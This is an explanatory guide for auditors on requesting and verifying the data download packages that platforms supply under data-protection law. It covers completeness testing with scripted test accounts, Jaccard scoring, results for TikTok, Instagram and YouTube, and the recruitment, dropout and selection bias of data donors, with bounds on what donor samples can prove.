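### The cost to companies

Answering requests by hand takes staff time, and a research campaign can concentrate that work on a few organisations. Some organisations told Mahieu and colleagues that earlier public campaigns had felt almost like a "distributed denial of service attack", in which attackers flood a website with traffic. The researchers thought the legal duty to answer justified their own study, but recommended that larger studies spread their requests across organisations.

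Industry groups complain more broadly that people abuse the right of access. According to noyb, pressure from German industry in particular led the European Commission to propose limiting the right to "data protection purposes". noyb opposes the proposal and cites its own survey of data protection officers, who oversee compliance inside companies. Over 70% said that data subject rights do not create a significant workload.

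That is evidence against the idea that most companies are overwhelmed by requests. It is weaker evidence about the companies that receive the most requests, or about the engineers and support staff who may have to do the searching, so the burden could still fall heavily on a minority. But a heavy workload would not explain incomplete answers from a large platform whose download tool compiles them automatically.

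AI tools may add to the burden by making long requests easy to write. In November 2026 the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance titled *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence*. The ICO accepts that such requests can be repetitive, unclear or far too broad, and that some cite non-existent cases or give false contact details. They are still valid if the person is clearly asking for their own data. A company can ask for clarification, take longer over a complex request and limit its search to what is reasonable and proportionate.

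An auditor can spare companies some trouble, and get better answers, by giving participants one short template that a person has checked. The ICO gives metadata as an example of the information of limited value that AI-drafted requests may seek, so participants who want metadata have another reason to explain why they need it. Participants would also do better to send the requests themselves than to authorise the auditor to send them, because the ICO warns companies about fake letters of authority and tells them to contact the person directly if they suspect one.

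## Checking that the data received is complete, correct and readable

When a data download package arrives, an auditor has only the company's word that it is complete. If a chatbot user's file lists no flagged messages, the safety filter may have flagged none, or the company may have left the flags out.

*Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) collects the problems researchers had in twelve projects that used donated data packages. In all twelve, the researchers could not tell whether data was missing, mostly because the companies did not say what they collected. Pöhn and Gruschka had the same problem with the seven services they examined. They could show that Microsoft's package was incomplete, because it lacked even the registration data, but they could not show that any of the other services' packages were complete.

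These doubts are common among researchers. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, cite a survey by Patti Valkenburg and colleagues of researchers who had used packages, in which 86% had concerns about reliability. The figure measures how widely researchers distrust packages, which is a different matter from how often packages are wrong. The concerns were mainly about three properties:

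- Completeness is whether the package contains everything it should for the period it covers.
- Correctness is whether its entries are accurate, including their times and their order.
- Consistency is whether the package stays the same across repeated requests and comparable users.

Karnam and colleagues tested whether the data that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube provide is complete, correct and readable. An auditor can reuse their method on other services. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the study for 2026.

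### Testing a package against a known record

The method compares a test account's package with the auditor's own log. Karnam and colleagues worked as follows:

1. They ran a test account on each platform.
2. A script controlled the mouse and keyboard. In each session it watched 20 to 25 short videos, for a random 15 to 60 seconds each. It also found the "like" button on the screen and liked some of the videos at random.
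3. Meanwhile the researchers saved all the traffic between the browser and the platform's servers in an HTTP Archive file, a standard format for such logs. This gave them their own list of what the account had watched and when.
4. They requested the account's data download package.
5. They compared the log of each session with the package closest to it in time.
6. They repeated this for nearly thirty sessions on each platform between October and December 2024.

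The log contains only what passes between the browser and the company. Auditors can use it to check the company's record of what the account did, but not what the company inferred from that activity, because a server can calculate an interest or an age estimate without sending it to the browser. This is a serious limit for auditors of AI systems, who often care most about the inferences. They could partly check these inferences by giving each test account a distinct habit, such as watching only football, and seeing whether the package lists a matching interest. The TikTok and Instagram packages included inferred interests, but YouTube's did not.

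Leschke and colleagues recommend giving test accounts invented identities that stay close to the truth, partly to avoid detection. Some companies require a phone number or even a device that no other account uses, so the auditor may need a spare phone and SIM card. Software that generates user profiles gave Leschke and colleagues inconsistent details for people outside the United States. They also suggest having test accounts message each other, so that no outsider's private messages end up in the data package. Because researchers tend to forget to use the accounts, Leschke and colleagues suggest setting reminders.

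Test accounts may break a platform's rules. Karnam and colleagues acknowledge that all three platforms prohibit automated bots, but argue that the benefits of the study outweigh any unintended harm. They kept sessions short to limit the load on the platforms. An auditor should settle whether to use test accounts with an ethics board before opening any, especially if the results may later support a legal complaint.

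### Scoring the comparison

Suppose the script watches 20 videos in a session. The package also has 20 entries for that session, but only 19 match videos in the log.

Completeness is the share of logged events that appear in the package:

19 ÷ 20 = 95%

Jaccard similarity measures how far two lists overlap. It is the number of items the lists share, divided by the number of different items in the two lists together. Here the lists share 19 items, one is only in the log and one is only in the package, which makes 21 different items:

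19 ÷ 21 = 0.905, or about 90%

An auditor who only counted entries would have found 20 in each list and concluded that the lists matched perfectly. Auditors therefore have to compare the lists entry by entry.

Karnam and colleagues calculated the Jaccard score for dates, for the identity of the video or its author, and for the two together. The combined score is the strictest. Suppose one of the 19 matching entries has the right video but the wrong time. Comparing videos alone still gives 19/21. If both the video and the time must match, only 18 entries do. That leaves two logged events and two package entries unmatched, so the score falls to 18/22, or about 82%. One wrong time lowers the score by almost nine percentage points because it counts as both a missing entry and an extra one.

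The auditor should decide beforehand how far apart two timestamps can be and still count as a match. In the tests, timestamps in the TikTok and YouTube packages were within five seconds of the log. Instagram's were off by up to a minute, which lowered its score.

The Jaccard score is a rough measure of correctness because it also falls when entries are missing. It ignores order too, so a package with every video in the wrong sequence could still score 100% on video identity. It is better to report the numbers of matched, missing and stray entries alongside the score, and to check the order separately.

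### Results on three platforms

| | TikTok | YouTube | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged activity found in the package | 100% | 99.5% | All activity in the home feed, but no videos watched in the reels feed |
| Combined Jaccard score for watched videos | 100% | 99.5% | 91% |
| Largest reported loss between two packages | None | 12% of the watch history | 6% of the like history |
| Watch history that real users received | Often about 180 or 455 days | The life of the account | Often about 6 or 13 days |

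YouTube's package lacked only 0.5% of the videos, or three or four of the roughly 600 or 700 in nearly thirty sessions of 20 to 25 videos each.

Instagram's gap is far more serious because the package left out every reel the account had watched, and reels are the short videos the study was designed to examine. The package did include the account's likes for those reels, so Instagram had clearly linked them to the account. A researcher who relied on the watch history alone would conclude that the user had seen no reels.

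Much of the shortfall in Instagram's 91% score comes from the weak way it identifies videos, and is not evidence that it invented entries. An entry in its watch history gives the author's name and the time but no link to the video, so it no longer matches the log if the author later changes their username or deletes their account.

To test consistency, Karnam and colleagues checked whether entries in an earlier package were still in a later one. They requested packages from TikTok and Instagram a week apart. They waited a month between YouTube requests because they feared that the platform would block them. Nearly 62% of the entries that disappeared from YouTube's history were advertisements, and the rest were videos YouTube no longer hosted.

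Entries may be missing because the platform lawfully deleted them, but their loss can still ruin a study of advertising or of harmful videos that the platform later removes. Auditors should request data packages early, repeat the request and keep every version. On Instagram, the watch history of the same test account sometimes covered 6 days and sometimes 13, so a participant who sent one request a month would lose more than half of their watch history.

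These figures come from one test account per platform, used in a desktop browser in late 2024. People mostly use these services on their phones, and the companies may have changed their tools since. TikTok's American business, for example, has changed ownership, and new terms took effect there on 22 January 2026. The method will still be useful when the scores are out of date, and an auditor should run it again shortly before collecting data from participants.

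### Passing the test and still differing between users

TikTok scored 100% on every measure with the test account, but the data packages it sent to real users varied greatly. Karnam and colleagues collected packages from 80 users, ten each in Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, Brazil, the United States and India. TikTok is banned in India, so they could test only the other two platforms there. Of the 49 people who had used TikTok for at least 450 days, some received about 180 days of watch history and others about 455, even within Germany and within France. People in the United States and Brazil generally received about 180 days.

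The test account could not have revealed this, because its logged activity went back less than three months. That is within either limit, so the account would have scored 100% whichever one TikTok applied. An auditor who wants to test such limits has to start accounts long before the audit.

If two people each watch 100 videos a day, but one receives 180 days of history and the other 455, their files will contain 18,000 and 45,500 videos. The second person will seem to watch two and a half times as much. The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing daily averages, or by using only the dates that both files cover. For each participant, the auditor should record the earliest and latest date in every part of the package, because different parts can have different limits. TikTok's like histories, for instance, did not cluster at 180 and 455 days.

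Whole files can also be missing. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which 466 people submitted TikTok data. Only 119, about a quarter, provided a watch history. The study suggests three reasons: the person had hardly used their account lately, a privacy setting had limited what TikTok kept, or the export had gone wrong. Only the last would be a fault in the package, but the missing file alone doesn't show which reason applies.

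In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), 100 people donated usable TikTok watch histories, but only 66 of them had a list of likes and 54 a list of shares. Some of the others may never have liked or shared anything. But the study also found that the lists people did receive were incomplete, so a missing list is not reliable evidence that someone had no likes or shares.

A gap can also affect every user at once. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) collected the data packages of 347 TikTok users for *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, and none contained any likes for a particular two-month period. The researchers suspect that TikTok's logging had failed. Comparing users with one another would not reveal this, because every file has the same gap. Plotting the number of entries per day across the whole sample would reveal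 it and takes only a few minutes.

Participants can also supply duplicate or invented files. Zannettou and colleagues paid people for their data, and some tried to earn more by submitting the same file under several email addresses. The researchers calculated the Jaccard similarity of every pair of watch histories and checked by hand any pair that scored above 0.2. They found 31 duplicates or near-duplicates, all of which scored at least 0.9. They also looked up the videos in each file, because an invented history would contain links that lead nowhere. They found no invented files.

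### Checks that need no test account

If auditors have no time to run test accounts, or need to check data that no script can produce, they can still find gaps by comparing the package with other material.

The easiest first check is to compare the data received with the company's privacy policy. WhatsApp's policy lists battery level and signal strength among the data it collects, but Pöhn and Gruschka found neither in their packages. This does not prove that WhatsApp withheld anything, because it may collect such data only sometimes or delete it quickly, but the participant can ask specifically about the missing items in a follow-up letter.

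Data that the app shows its user is stronger evidence, because the company must hold the data to display it. Karnam and colleagues found that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube all show people how long they spend in the app, but none included this in the package. The auditor should first check whether the missing data is in another package from the same company. For example, YouTube's package had no like history or login history, but the package for the wider Google account had both.

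Comparing an old data package with a new one can reveal gaps in either. Amazon's 2023 packages contained 44 files that Pöhn and Gruschka had not received in 2018, although the data in them dated from 2018 or before. One was a Prime Video viewing history with entries from 2014. Unless Amazon obtained those records later, it held them in 2018 and did not supply them. Outside auditors can rarely get stronger evidence that an answer was incomplete, but in this case it took five years to emerge.

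Participants can also read their own files and point out mistakes. The auditor then has to decide whether each mistake is in the company's records or only in the copy it sent. Amazon's shopping profile for a male user contained the entry "female". If Amazon had that on record, the package was correct, because it accurately reproduced a wrong inference. In one of the projects that Hase and colleagues reviewed, Google's location data showed people travelling 200 kilometres on foot in half an hour. In an AI audit, an error like this can be the most valuable thing in the file, so the auditor should not remove it as bad data.

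### Format and meaning

A package can contain every event and still not allow an auditor to work out what happened. An entry in TikTok's watch history has a link and a time, but no title or author. In the packages that Zannettou and colleagues collected, TikTok listed people's comments without the videos they had commented on. Instagram splits what a person has seen into separate files for advertisements, posts and videos, so a researcher who misses one will undercount.

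Researchers can look up missing details elsewhere, but only for material that is still online. Zannettou and colleagues obtained descriptions of 83% of the 4.9 million different videos in their sample, and *Counting How the Seconds Count* obtained them for about 70% of each person's history. Most of the remaining videos had disappeared or become private. These gaps would most affect studies of harmful content, which most need the videos that platforms removed for breaking their rules.

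Even a field that looks simple may need interpretation. TikTok's package shows when a person started a video but not how long they watched it. Zannettou and colleagues estimated the viewing time from the gap before the next video began, and treated any gap of more than 105 seconds as a break. Someone who put their phone down for a minute would therefore count as having watched for that minute. Similarly, Hase and colleagues note that researchers don't know whether YouTube lists a video as "seen" once it appears on the screen or only after it has been there for a while.

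Missing context is a particular problem for audits of recommendation systems. Data packages generally do not show whether the platform recommended an item, a friend sent it or the user searched for it. A watch history can therefore show that someone saw a hundred videos about dieting, but not whether the algorithm was the reason. TikTok does not mark which watched videos were advertisements, and none of the three platforms explains in its package why it chose a particular advertisement for a particular person.

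Packages also change without notice. In *Volatility of data download packages*, Carrière, Boeschoten and de Schipper (2023) ran two test accounts, one on an Apple device and one on an Android device, across ten platforms for five months. They collected between 9 and 15 packages per account and scored the change from one package to the next as the number of files and folders deleted or moved, divided by the number in the earlier package. If a package has 50 files and folders, and two are deleted and one is moved, the score is 3/50, or 0.06. New files do not count, because they don't disrupt software written for the old layout.

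Netflix scored zero throughout. Facebook was among the least stable. Its file names changed regularly, minor files disappeared and reappeared, and the language of the files changed on the Android account. TikTok's structure stayed the same, but the web addresses inside it changed, which a comparison of folders would not show.

Changes like these may cause the researcher's software to produce false findings. A program that looks for a file under its old name won't find it, and may record that the person had no activity. Translation can cause the same error, since Hase and colleagues report that Google translates its file names and Instagram translates the names of its data fields. In one of the projects they reviewed, Google started supplying different file formats during data collection and did not reply when the researchers asked how to fix the problem. The software should stop and report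 an error if it can't find a file, and the auditor should test it on packages in every language that participants use. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) still lists differences in naming, detail and completeness among the main burdens of this kind of research.

Some files are barely usable. In July 2025 noyb filed complaints against TikTok, AliExpress and WeChat. It said that TikTok had supplied only part of one person's data, in an unstructured form that was "impossible to understand", that AliExpress had sent a broken file that would open only once, and that WeChat had not answered. TikTok did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Star's *TikTok hit by fresh complaint over data access* (2025).

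TikTok also achieved the best scores in the tests by Karnam and colleagues, which compared watched and liked videos with a log. Because noyb asked the wider question of whether one person had received all their data in a form they could read, TikTok could do badly on it despite those scores.

### Missing explanations

None of the packages from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube stated the purposes of the processing, the recipients of the data or how long the company would keep it, and none included a guide to what the files meant. Some of this information is in the companies' privacy policies, but Karnam and colleagues argue that the companies must supply it with the data. The EDPB's view that answers must fit the individual supports this argument.

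The auditor should request any missing information in writing before calling the response incomplete, although this doesn't always work. When noyb's complainants sent follow-up questions to TikTok and AliExpress, both companies repeated their privacy policies. A participant who cannot interpret a score or a field name can cite what the CJEU said about context in the CRIF case.

### Whether people can understand their packages

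The GDPR also requires companies to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language. To find out how well the packages meet these requirements, Karnam and colleagues surveyed 400 people, 100 each in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Participants saw the three platforms' formats side by side, without the platforms' names, and ranked the formats on every requirement except ease of access. Each person judged two requirements, so 200 people judged each one. The table gives the share who ranked each platform first for the package as a whole.

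| Requirement | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and plain language | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Intelligible | 63% | About 18% | About 18% |
| Transparent | 46% | 19% | 35% |
| Concise | 43% | 35% | 22% |

Instagram came first on all four, although its package had failed the completeness test. People who saw it couldn't have known that the reels were missing. Participants' satisfaction with a package is therefore not evidence that it is complete. In this survey, "transparent" means only that a format looked open to the people judging it.

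A ranking also cannot show whether the top-ranked package is good enough. The survey did not test whether people could use a package to answer a question about themselves, which would have been better evidence of understanding. The participants may also have been unusually well informed, since they came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Nearly 72% already knew about the right of access, and taking part in research accounted for a fifth of the reasons people gave for having used it.

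Respondents defined a concise package as one that gives only what is important and a transparent package as one that discloses everything, so no single format is likely to satisfy everyone. Karnam and colleagues responded with a free browser extension, Know Your Data, that lets people switch between a short summary, the raw data and a version that explains each field. It runs on the user's own computer, so the researchers never receive the data. When the researchers asked another 120 people what they wanted to learn from their packages, 17.5% of the responses concerned why the company collected the data, who had access to it, how long the company would keep it or how to control it, much of which was missing from the packages.

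Participants who can't understand their data packages can't spot errors in them or give properly informed consent to sharing them. It is worth testing the instructions on a few people who have never seen such a file.

### Warning signs

The auditor should go through this list before analysing any packages, and again whenever a new batch arrives.

| Warning sign | What it does to the study's conclusions |
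|---|---|
| The package lacks events that a test account logged | Counts of that activity are minimums. The study cannot claim that someone did not see or do something. |
| The package has entries that the log lacks | Some recorded behaviour may not be the user's. Check the log for faults before blaming the company. |
| There are likes for items that are not in the watch history | The history omits a kind of content, so estimates of what people saw are too low. |
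| Many histories start the same number of days before the request | The company probably limits the period. Totals are not comparable between people, but daily averages may be. |
| Entries disappear between two requests | Later packages understate advertisements and removed content, and a fall over time may not be real. |
| Every participant has a gap on the same dates | Any trend across those dates is unreliable. Leave them out. |
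| A file is missing for some participants | The study must treat the values as unknown. Counting them as zero makes people look inactive. |
| File names, formats or languages change | An apparent change in behaviour may come from the researcher's own software. |
| Entries do not identify the item | The study can say when someone watched and perhaps whose video it was, but not what was in it. |
| Advertisements, recommendations and chosen items are mixed together | The study cannot attribute what people saw to the algorithm or to their own choices. |
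| Scores or labels come without an explanation | The study can report the values and compare them, but not say what they measure. |
| Purposes, recipients or storage periods are missing | The package cannot support any claim about training, sharing or deletion, and silence does not mean "none". |
| Two participants' histories are nearly identical | The study may have counted one person twice. |

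## Pooling data from many people and generalising from it

A data download package that passes every check still describes only one person. To find out how a platform treats its users in general, an auditor has to persuade many of them to request their packages and share part of the data. Researchers call this data donation, although they sometimes pay participants, and have used it to collect watch histories, drivers' job records and ChatGPT conversations. Most people they invite donate nothing. Those who donate may differ from the rest in the behaviour being studied, so applying the results to everyone else is risky.

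### From invitation to stored data

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many young adults see gambling advertisements on Instagram. The auditor first asks people, often members of a survey panel, to fill in a questionnaire. Boeschoten and colleagues recommend combining every data donation with a questionnaire, because the answers give some information about people who later drop out.

Participants then request their own data packages. They need exact instructions, because the company may offer several formats, periods and kinds of data. For *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked German Facebook users for their data. Facebook offered 47 separate packages. The researchers wanted two, covering three months, and used screenshots to guide people through each step.

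Participants then have to wait for their data and come back later. Instagram, for example, typically takes between several hours and several days to prepare a package. In *Investigating Usage of TikTok for Information and Advice-Seeking*, Ur, Bryson and Jennings tell people to save a link and return to the study when TikTok's file is ready. Asking for more data can lengthen the wait. In an experiment reported in *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026), researchers asked some Facebook and Instagram users for the default one year of data and others for their entire history. Fewer of those asked for their entire history finished, which the researchers attribute mainly to slower delivery and not to privacy worries. An auditor who needs only last month's advertisements should therefore not ask for ten years of history.

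Once the package arrives, software on the participant's device filters it. Wedel and Ohme (2026), in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, used an open-source program called Port. A participant opens her package in Port, and the researchers' script extracts the parts they need, such as the times and links in a watch history. She can search the extracted entries and delete any she does not want to share. If she consents, Port sends the remaining entries to the researchers. Everything else in the package, including her private messages, stays on her device.

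*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* compares Port with several alternatives and introduces a new one, CANDOR. The table covers four of them.

| Tool | What it suits | What reaches the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Port | Any package for which the researchers can write a script | The entries that the script extracts and the participant approves |
| Data Donation Module | Institutions that run many studies and want a built-in questionnaire | Filtered entries, linked to survey answers |
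| Dona | Messages on WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram | The time and length of each message, with codes in place of names |
| CANDOR | Studies that need the text, images or sound itself | Content that the participant selects, with identifying details removed |

Local filtering protects participants, but the auditor cannot go back to the original file if the script turns out to be wrong. Facebook changed the structure of its package during Wedel and Ohme's second round of data collection, and their script failed on an unknown number of donations. Boeschoten and colleagues give the simpler example of a script that looks for images ending in ".jpg" and misses those ending in ".png". Filtering can also hide the gaps that matter most in an audit of the company. The script should therefore send back the name of each file in the package and the first and last date in it, so that the auditor can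 spot missing material without seeing the files' contents.

Few people use the option to delete entries. Of the 297 who donated in Wedel and Ohme's first round, 40 (13.5%) removed something, mostly searches, comments and lists of followers, which anyone can understand at a glance. Nobody removed entries from a TikTok watch history, which contains only links and times, though someone who deleted the whole history would not have counted as a donor. The consent has a weakness here, because ten thousand links can reveal a person's illness or debts even though hardly anyone could tell that by reading the list.

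Participants who deleted entries often removed most of a list, with an average of 80% of entries removed from the lists they edited on Facebook. The auditor should record how many entries each person deletes. Otherwise, a participant who removed her searches will look like someone who rarely searched.

When participants upload their files, the auditor has to match each file to the right questionnaire. Keusch and colleagues gave every participant a four-character code to add to the file names by hand. Some left it out, and the researchers could not match 38 of the 722 packages they received. A tool that passes the code along automatically avoids this loss.

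An auditor's organisation that stores donated data legally becomes the controller of that data, so donors can send it access requests. It should keep names and contact details apart from the data, limit who can open the files and set a date for deleting them. Boeschoten and colleagues add that participants should be told the full package is still on their own device, where someone else might find it.

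### Other people in the files

A participant can consent to sharing her own data, but her data package may also contain messages from friends, comments by strangers and photographs of people who have never heard of the study. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* points out that researchers must still protect these other people, even though she has a right to obtain the package.

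The safest approach is to avoid collecting information that identifies other people. Keusch and colleagues chose Facebook's login records and its list of topics that supposedly interest the user because neither contains such information. If the auditor needs a file that does, the script can keep only part of each entry. Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, studied how people engage with news on social media. Their software replaced every name that wasn't on a list of news organisations with a placeholder. A record of following the German news programme Tagesschau stayed readable, while a record of following a friend became "You started following" and a blank label.

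Mulder (2026), in *From Surveys to Digital Traces*, calls this kind of filter a whitelist, since it lets through only what the researchers have chosen in advance. A blacklist lets everything through except identifying details. It leaves more data for questions nobody has thought of yet, but it misses any identifying detail its designers did not foresee, such as a nickname or a street mentioned in a message. A whitelist is therefore the better default for an audit whose question is already settled.

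The script can also convert sensitive material into a less sensitive result before anything leaves the device. Boeschoten and colleagues suggest classifying the expressions in a teenager's photographs locally and sending only labels such as "unhappy". The researchers then cannot check the labels against the photographs.

Researchers can answer some questions only by collecting the text of messages. The times and lengths of messages can show whether two people write to each other equally often, but not whether they are supporting or insulting each other. Researchers who collect the text have to remove names afterwards, and Leschke and colleagues warn that people could still be re-identified, especially when someone publishes one person's data packages from several companies together.

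### How many people drop out

People who agree to donate their data often fail to do so. The table shows four groups for which researchers counted both the people who agreed and the people who donated. One comes from the American research organisation NORC, which described its first test in *Using ‘Ethically Sourced’ Social Media Data to Study Health Marketing Algorithms*.

| Study | Starting group | Agreed to donate | Donated |
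|---|---|---|---|
| Mulder, WhatsApp | 4,800 people invited from a Dutch panel | 929 (19%) | 492 (10%) |
| NORC, Facebook and Instagram | 1,100 members of an American panel | About 400 (36%) | About 200 (18%) |
| Keusch and colleagues, Facebook | 1,092 German users who had completed a survey | 725 (66%) | 345 (32%) |
| Hase and Haim, four platforms | 2,039 people in Germany who had completed a survey | 52% | 12% |

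The studies calculated their donation rates from different starting groups. Mulder counted everyone invited, including the quarter who ignored the questionnaire. Among those who answered it, the donation rate was nearly 14%, close to Hase and Haim's figure. About 300 of the people NORC asked had no account on either platform, and a quarter of the rest donated. Keusch and colleagues started with people who already let researchers track at least one of their devices, which helps explain their high rate. Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Can't get enough data?*, put the usual ceiling at about 25% when researchers ask for data at the end of a survey.

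In all four groups, about half or more of the people who agreed to donate did not go on to do so, including 47% in Mulder's study and 77% in Hase and Haim's. Hypothetical questions about willingness to donate are therefore a poor guide to how many people an auditor needs to invite. An auditor who needs 500 donors and expects a 10% donation rate has to invite 5,000 people.

People who refuse to donate their data give different reasons from those who try and fail. Of the 140 people who told Keusch and colleagues why they would not donate, 24% wanted to protect their privacy and 20% feared misuse of the data. Of the 41 who tried to donate and explained why they failed, 83% reported a technical problem. Reassurance about privacy can therefore help only with refusals, and simpler software only with failed attempts.

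### What payment and persuasion change

According to Hase and Haim, earlier studies found that money increases participation, although much of that research asked people only what they would do. Among the studies above, Keusch and colleagues offered two euros' worth of points, while Hase and Haim entered donors in a draw for a 50-euro voucher. Wedel and Ohme paid five euros for the first platform and three for each further one, and 12.8% of their 2,318 participants donated. Wedel and Ohme suspect the payment had little effect because it was roughly equal to what people received for the survey alone.

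None of these studies randomly varied the payment, and they also differed in platform, panel and number of steps, so comparing their donation rates does not show how much a higher payment would raise them. Payment also gives people a reason to submit the same file twice, as some of Zannettou and colleagues' TikTok donors did.

Hase and Haim ran experiments on three ways to raise participation without paying more. Offering people an analysis of their own media use made no difference in the large online panel, where 12% donated with or without it. A video about how donations could help society made no difference either. In a smaller study of 345 students, help from a member of the research team seemed to lower participation. Of the students who had no help, 24% donated, compared with 19% of those who had help requesting the package and 16% of those who had help uploading it. The help was compulsory,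 so it may have felt like another chore. The student sample was smaller than planned, so these differences are only weak evidence that help lowers participation.

Persuading people after they refuse may work slightly better. *Can tailored recruitment messaging increase digital trace data donation compliance?* (2026) reports on a study that asked 5,595 people to donate data. Messages written in advance for people with low digital skills or little trust in science had no statistically significant effect. But when the researchers replied to each person's reason for refusing, 5% agreed to donate, though they didn't necessarily go on to do so, and another 28% said the researchers could contact them again.

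### How donors differ from everyone else

Several studies show that donors are not a random sample of the people invited, so a low donation rate can distort the results as well as cost money. Hase and Haim compared donors with everyone who had answered their survey. In the online panel, the share with good technical skills was 14 percentage points higher among donors, and the share with strong privacy concerns was 10 points lower. Donors also leaned further left politically and used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube more often. Age, gender and education made no consistent difference.

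For an audit of a recommendation system, the difference in use is the most serious, because people who spend more time on a platform usually see more of everything. Some of Hase and Haim's students told interviewers that they would not donate because they never used the platforms for news, so their data was "unimportant". But a study of news on social media needs these people, because without them it would overestimate how much news people see.

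Keusch and colleagues found no difference in how often donors and non-donors used Facebook, but people who trusted Facebook less were more likely to complete a donation, perhaps because they wanted to see what it held on them. If some of them distrust the company because of bad experiences on its platform, a sample of donors will overrepresent those experiences. Keusch (2025) found that older adults who donated data from their phones were healthier and more active than the full sample, which would directly bias a study of physical activity.

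An auditor therefore cannot look up a standard correction and has to measure the differences in each study. The questionnaire should ask about age and gender, and also about whatever is most likely to affect the result, such as hours of use.

### What a sample of donors can prove

Suppose an auditor invites 5,000 people to donate their data and 500 (10%) do. The files show that 150 donors (30%) saw gambling advertisements. What share of the 5,000 saw them?

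Nobody knows anything about the other 4,500. If none of them saw the advertisements, the share is

150 ÷ 5,000 = 3%

If all of them did, it is

(150 + 4,500) ÷ 5,000 = 93%

The true share of invited people who saw the content could be anywhere between 3% and 93% unless the auditor assumes something about those who did not donate. If *d* is the share of invited people who donate and *s* is the share of donors who saw the content, the lowest possible share is *d* × *s* and the highest is *d* × *s* + (1 − *d*). The gap between them is 1 − *d*, the share who did not donate.

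| Share who donate | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 93% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 65% |
| 80% | 24% | 44% |

The 10% in this example is realistic, since it matches the donation rate in Mulder's WhatsApp study. Even at a donation rate of 25%, which Rodewald and colleagues describe as a typical ceiling, the range covers three-quarters of all possible answers.

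If chance alone had picked the 500 donors, the usual margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. A larger study, with 50,000 donors out of 500,000 people invited, would cut that margin to less than half a point but leave the range at 3% to 93%. A report that gives only the margin of error makes the result look far more certain than it is.

The lower limit is still useful because it requires no assumption about people who did not donate their data. For example, a single gambling advertisement in one 16-year-old donor's file can disprove a company's claim that it never shows such advertisements to minors.

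For a more ambitious claim, the auditor can work out what would have to be true of the non-donors and let readers judge how likely that is. To claim that at least 10% of the people invited saw the advertisements, the auditor needs 500 people who saw them and already has 150 among the donors. The remaining 350 would be 7.8% of the non-donors. The claim therefore fails only if the rate among non-donors was below 7.8%, about a quarter of the 30% rate among donors.

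The auditor can also state an assumption about how much non-donors differ from donors. If the rate among non-donors was between half and double the rate among donors, then between 15% and 60% of non-donors saw the advertisements, and the share among everyone invited was between 16.5% and 57%. That range is still wide, but it rests on one assumption that critics can see and dispute.

All these figures are based on the assumption that each donor's file is complete. If some donors deleted entries, or the company left entries out, more than 150 donors may have seen the advertisements. The lower limit still holds as long as the entries in the files are genuine.

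### What weighting and panels can repair

Weighting gives more influence to kinds of people who are too rare among the donors. Suppose half of the people invited have good technical skills, but 80% of the donors do. Among skilled donors, 35% saw the advertisements, and among the others 10% did. The unweighted result is

0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%

If the auditor gives the two groups their true sizes, it becomes

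0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 10% = 22.5%

This corrects the result only if donors and non-donors with the same level of skill saw similar things. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", which is a confusing name because donors and non-donors can still differ greatly, as long as the measured characteristics explain the differences. Boeschoten and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable if the survey includes questions closely related to the result. Without a survey of non-donors, the auditor doesn't have the characteristics needed for this correction.

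Hase and Haim are more doubtful because auditors often cannot test the assumption or may lack the relevant facts, such as how long each person waited for a package before giving up. Weighting also makes the result depend on fewer people. In the example, the 100 unskilled donors represent half of everyone invited, so each counts four times as much as a skilled donor.

Recruiting from a probability panel helps an auditor learn about the people who don't donate their data. The Dutch LISS panel has about 7,500 members and started from a random sample drawn by the national statistics office. An auditor who invites its members knows who received the invitation and what those who declined said in earlier surveys, and can link the survey answers to official registers. An auditor who recruits volunteers through an advertisement doesn't know who ignored it. But inviting people at random does not make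 the donors a random sample, and 90% of the LISS members invited to the WhatsApp study did not donate.

Panels can also ask earlier donors for data again. In three LISS studies, Mulder found that between 40% and 60% of earlier donors gave data again, compared with 6–10% of members who had never donated. Returning to earlier donors saves money, but a study that relies on them has a sample selected twice for willingness to donate.

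The evidence on relationships between variables is more encouraging. In *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, Bruns (2026) describes a conference talk by the researcher Ernesto de León, who invited about 4,600 people from a Dutch probability sample to donate their data. The 500 who did had stronger digital skills and more trust in science than the full sample. They were also older and less left-leaning, the reverse of the political difference that Hase and Haim found. Still, correlations involving people's use of news, social media and search engines were often similar in the two groups, although some changed direction.

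It is safer to say that heavier users see more gambling content than to say that 30% of users see it. An auditor still has to argue in each case that the relationship holds among people who did not donate their data, because de León's comparison did not cover everything a data package can reveal.

### Platform audits built on donated packages

Advertising was an early subject for such audits. For *What Twitter Knows* (2020), Wei, Stamos and colleagues collected the Twitter data packages of 231 users. These listed the advertisements each person had seen and the targeting criteria they had matched, such as age or interests. The researchers sorted the criteria into types, then asked participants about examples from their own files.

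Data packages from 231 volunteers showed that advertisers on Twitter widely used targeting methods that earlier research had largely ignored. Advertisers uploaded lists of specific people to reach, asked Twitter to find others who resembled their existing customers, and targeted people who had already dealt with them. Participants considered these methods among the most invasive. The sample did not have to be representative to show that such targeting existed, but it could not establish how common the targeting was among all Twitter users. The packages also could not show how an advertiser had obtained the names on its list, or why Twitter had chosen one advertisement over others aimed at the same person.

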